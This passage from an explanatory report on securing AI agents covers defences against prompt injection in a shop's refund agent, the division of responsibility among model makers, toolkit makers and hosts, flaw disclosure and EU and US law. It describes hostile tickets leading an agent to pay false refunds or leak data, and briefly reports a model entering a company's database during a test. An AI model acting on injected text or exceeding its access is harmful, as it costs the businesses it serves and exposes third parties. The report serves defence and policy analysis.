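The first two measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't reduce the damage it could do. The limits on refunds and lookups reduce the damage most, and they cost the shop relatively little. With those limits alone, and the original 5 percent success rate, ten hostile tickets would cost at most $50 a month on average. Having a clerk approve all 2,000 refunds would take 33 hours and cost far more than it saved.

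For a bank or a hospital, the same comparison could favor approval or CaMeL, because one wrong transfer or leaked record can cause far more than $100 in damage. However, OpenAI's guide warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult may push people toward tools with less oversight. For example, if every refund needs two approvals, the refund manager may secretly connect her own agent to the payment account.

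The $50 estimate also depends on hostile tickets staying rare, but a successful attack is likely to attract more. The shop could guard against that by capping the agent's total daily refunds and alerting a manager when it reaches the cap. But if a supplier ships a bad batch of kettles, the cap will delay refunds to honest customers until someone raises it.

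## Who is responsible for the security of an agent?

Six parties have some control over the security of an agent like the shop's, and each knows something the others don't or can change something they can't. The shop, for example, can cap its agent's refunds on its own, but it can't retrain the model or repair the official SDK.

| Party | In the shop's case | What only this party can see | What only this party can change |
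|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Anthropic or OpenAI | How it trained the model, and its unpublished test results | The training that affects how often the model follows hostile text |
| Toolkit maker | The company behind the SDK | Flaws that researchers have reported to it privately | The official code and its default settings |
| Host | The provider of a hosted agent platform | Activity on the machines that run the harness | The harness and the system that stores credentials |
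| Publisher of a connected tool | The delivery company | The code that its MCP server really runs | The tool's behavior and description |
| Builder of the agent | The shop | Which of its records strangers can write to | The agent's tools, permissions and refund limits |
| User | The customer, or the clerk who approves refunds | Whether the kettle arrived cracked (the customer) | The claim itself, or the decision to approve it |

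One company often has several of these roles. For a customer of Managed Agents, Anthropic is the model maker, the toolkit maker and the host.

Suppose a hostile ticket leads the agent to refund $95 for a toaster that arrived intact. The model maker could have trained the model to resist such text more often, but it could not have known whether the toaster was broken. The delivery company had a record of an undamaged box but no control over the refund. The shop could have made its payment code require a damage record, which would have stopped the payment however the model reacted to the ticket. The shop was therefore in the best position to prevent this loss.

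The answer changes if a flaw in the SDK lets an attacker run commands on the shop's server. The attacker might then change the refund limit itself. Few small shops could find or repair such a flaw, so the SDK's maker has to fix it first, and then someone has to install the fix on the shop's server.

### A library or a hosted service

A shop that moves from a library to a hosted service hands over several security tasks but keeps others.

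| Task | With a library | With a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in the harness | The toolkit maker writes the fix, and the shop installs it | The provider does both |
| Securing the computers that run the harness | The shop | The provider |
| Containing programs that the model writes | The shop | The provider, or the shop if it connects its own sandbox |
| Storing credentials for outside tools | The shop | The provider, if the shop uses its vault |
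| Choosing the agent's tools and permissions | The shop | The shop |
| Checking refunds in the payment code | The shop | The shop |
| Retesting the agent when the model changes | The shop | The shop |

The last three tasks depend on the shop's own business, so no provider can take them over completely. Even if a provider's machines are perfectly secure, an agent running on them could still pay a refund to anyone who asks.

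Hosting also creates a target that many customers share. The coding agent OpenCode has a hosted service called Console, which teams use to share access to AI models. According to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026), OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, confirmed a breach of Console in October 2026 that exposed customers' stored keys for AI services. Customers couldn't have fixed the breached system and could only replace their keys afterward. The sign-in flaw in OpenCode itself put developers' own computers at risk, and only users could install the new version that fixed it.

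Contracts affect who pays for a loss, but not who could have prevented it. OpenAI publishes its Agents SDK under the MIT license, which provides the code "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. A shop that runs the SDK therefore can't count on OpenAI to cover a loss, even if a flaw in OpenAI's code caused it.

### Safe defaults and trusted inputs

The dispute over local commands in MCP was part of a wider disagreement about how much toolkit makers should do to prevent mistakes by developers who use their code.

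The argument for safe defaults is that many developers never change a setting. If a default is dangerous, each of them has to discover the danger separately, whereas the toolkit maker can remove it once for everybody. Suppose 1,000 firms use a toolkit with a risky option, which 100 of them need, and 300 of the others never look at the setting. Turning the option on by default exposes 400 firms, while leaving it off exposes only the 100 that choose to turn it on. Langflow's automatic login is a good candidate to turn off by default, since hardly anyone needs it on a public server.

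The opposing argument is that only the developer knows which inputs are trustworthy. An SDK can't determine, for example, whether a session identifier came from a shop's own database or from a stranger. If it treated every input as hostile, it would block a good deal of legitimate work, and developers would then turn the protection off, possibly for everything.

The support agent shows where each argument applies. It doesn't need a shell or open internet access, and it should never run for a thousand passes. A toolkit maker can turn off the first two and cap the third without knowing anything about the shop. Refunds are harder for the toolkit maker to restrict. The toolkit could require approval for every call that changes something, but the clerk would face 2,000 requests a month, and the shop would soon disable the rule. The toolkit maker can't set a $100 refund limit either, because that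 is a business decision.

Trust is even harder to label, because it can vary within a single record. An order record might contain a price that the shop set and a delivery note that the customer typed. A toolkit that labeled the whole order database as trusted would treat the customer's note as trusted too. Only the shop can tell which field to trust, and its own developers may forget about the note.

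Toolkit makers should therefore disable, by default, powers that few agents need, and leave decisions about business limits and trust to the developer. Where no default suits most users, the toolkit can require the developer to choose before it starts. Langflow, for instance, could ask whether other people will be able to reach the server and require a password if so, which would take the developer a minute.

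### Telling users about a fix

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker. The maker releases a fix, then publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, normally with a CVE number. For example, *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in a component that connects another agent toolkit to OpenCode. The flaw let untrusted code in the sandbox use tools outside it, and the entry lists version 1.0.28 as the fix. Automatic scanners compare a firm's installed software with such entries, so they can warn the firm even if nobody there reads security news.

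Pillar Security privately reported OpenCode's sign-in flaw at the end of August 2026. A month later, Poireault writes, Anomaly confirmed receiving the report but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning they weren't among the attacks OpenCode was designed to withstand. Anomaly fixed the flaw on September 28 in version 1.18.33, without a CVE number or an advisory. Pillar disclosed the flaw publicly on October 19 and complained that scanners wouldn't detect the affected versions, which went back to 1.0.137. OpenCode has more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, so many people may have needed the warning.

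Anomaly's reply has some merit, because users choose which servers to connect, and a malicious server can do harm in other ways that no update to OpenCode would prevent. But a developer who signs in to a server hasn't agreed to let it run programs on her computer. And even if the flaw falls outside the threat model, Anomaly thought it worth fixing, and users needed to know that to decide how soon to update.

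Staying silent about a flaw until people have updated works poorly for open-source software, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A delay of a few days would be defensible, but Anomaly had published nothing when Pillar disclosed the flaw three weeks after the fix. Anomaly also knew the usual procedure. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), a US government record, links to an advisory on an earlier OpenCode flaw, a missing login check that became public in January.

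Pillar assigned the 9.8 severity score itself, and Poireault reports no attacks that used the flaw. But a firm that updates only when its scanner finds a vulnerability would have kept the vulnerable version.

### Law in force

Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) explains that companies have mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily until now. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union regulation on the security of software and connected devices, has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

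According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a toolkit maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its SDK, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. Article 14 of the Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users.

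OpenCode's flaw probably didn't trigger this duty. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it without the system owner's permission. According to Sorena, a compliance vendor, the Commission's guidance exempts flaws found in good-faith testing unless there is such evidence. Pillar's discovery would fall under that exemption. Langflow, which attackers have exploited repeatedly, is closer to the cases the duty is meant for.

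Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that most of the Act applies only from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to make their products secure by default and by design, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Annex I will also require them to publish information about a flaw once they have released a fix, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to update. A manufacturer that fixed a flaw as quietly as Anomaly did, and never published anything about it, would then be breaking the law.

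The Act doesn't cover every party in the same way.

| Party | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A company that sells software in the EU | A manufacturer, with the full set of duties |
| A company that gives away an SDK and earns money from the models behind it | Probably a manufacturer, because the Act's preamble counts a free platform that brings in other revenue as commercial |
| An organization that supports open-source software for commercial use without selling it | An open-source steward, with lighter duties |
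| A volunteer who contributes code | Outside the Act |
| A hosted service | Covered if it forms part of a product, meaning that the product's maker is responsible for the service and the product needs it for one of its functions |
| The shop | Probably outside the Act, because it uses its agent but doesn't sell it |

According to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026), the obligations of open-source makers depend on whether they make a profit, so a donation-funded project that makes no profit has lighter obligations than a company. Open-source stewards need a security policy and a process for handling flaws, but noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that they don't face administrative fines. The foundation that holds MCP may well be a steward, and TechTarget lists stewards among those who must already report.

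According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty also applies after a manufacturer has stopped supporting a product, though the manufacturer doesn't have to search its past products for attacks. A company that abandons a toolkit would still have to report an attack it learns about, but it would not have to write a fix once the support period is over. Firms that still use the toolkit might therefore be warned about an attack without receiving a fix.

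### Voluntary standards

In the United States, NIST has begun work on voluntary standards for agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage "industry-led technical standards and protocols", according to OODA Loop's *NIST agentic AI initiative looks to get handle on security*. The initiative's subjects include identity, permissions, cooperation between different vendors' agents, and testing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

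NIST started by asking for comments on agent security by March 9 and on a paper about agents' identity and authorization by April 2, according to Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor. It planned to hold meetings with particular industries from April and to publish guidelines and sample designs. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, urged NIST to begin with identity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. That seems sensible, given how much separate identities help in tracing a bad refund.

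Voluntary standards can still affect what companies do. Pillsbury expects that NIST's work may influence procurement requirements. If a large retailer refused to buy from suppliers whose agents lacked separate identities, those suppliers would have a strong reason to follow a standard that the law doesn't require. The shop would not face this pressure because it sells kettles to the public.

### Proposed laws

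The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with no legal force, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, about two weeks after an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules.

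Maloy is its only Republican backer. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three bills on advanced AI now before Congress, but point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The liability rule fits the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's database during a test, since the company had no part in the test and Anthropic hadn't intended the intrusion. It fits the support agent less well. A bad refund costs the shop money, but the shop is the developer's customer, not a third party. A leaked address harms a third party, but an attacker may have caused the leak and the shop may have given the agent too much access. Whether the leak counts as the model's unintended action would depend on the bill's definitions and how courts read them.

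Other proposals would divide liability differently. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan had proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. Their proposal covers the models' users as well as their makers, so it could apply to a firm like the shop.

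Courts could also act without a new statute. Under American negligence law, a victim normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the victim can't see how a company trained or tested its model. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that when a model's conduct closely resembles a deliberate wrong or a crime, a jury should hear the case without further proof of carelessness.

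The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that goes further and would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable, even if they were careful. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses. The institute's separate product liability bill would let a victim sue developers, distributors and the firms that deploy a model, and each would bear a share based on its contribution to the harm.

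Shared liability suits agents better, because several parties can usually prevent the same loss. Suppose the shop's agent leaks customers' addresses after the shop gave it access to every order. If the model's developer alone had to pay, the shop would have less reason to limit that access. But to divide the cost, a court would have to decide how much the model, the toolkit and the permissions each contributed to the leak. The best evidence would be the trace, but with a hosted service, the trace is kept by the provider, which may also be a defendant.
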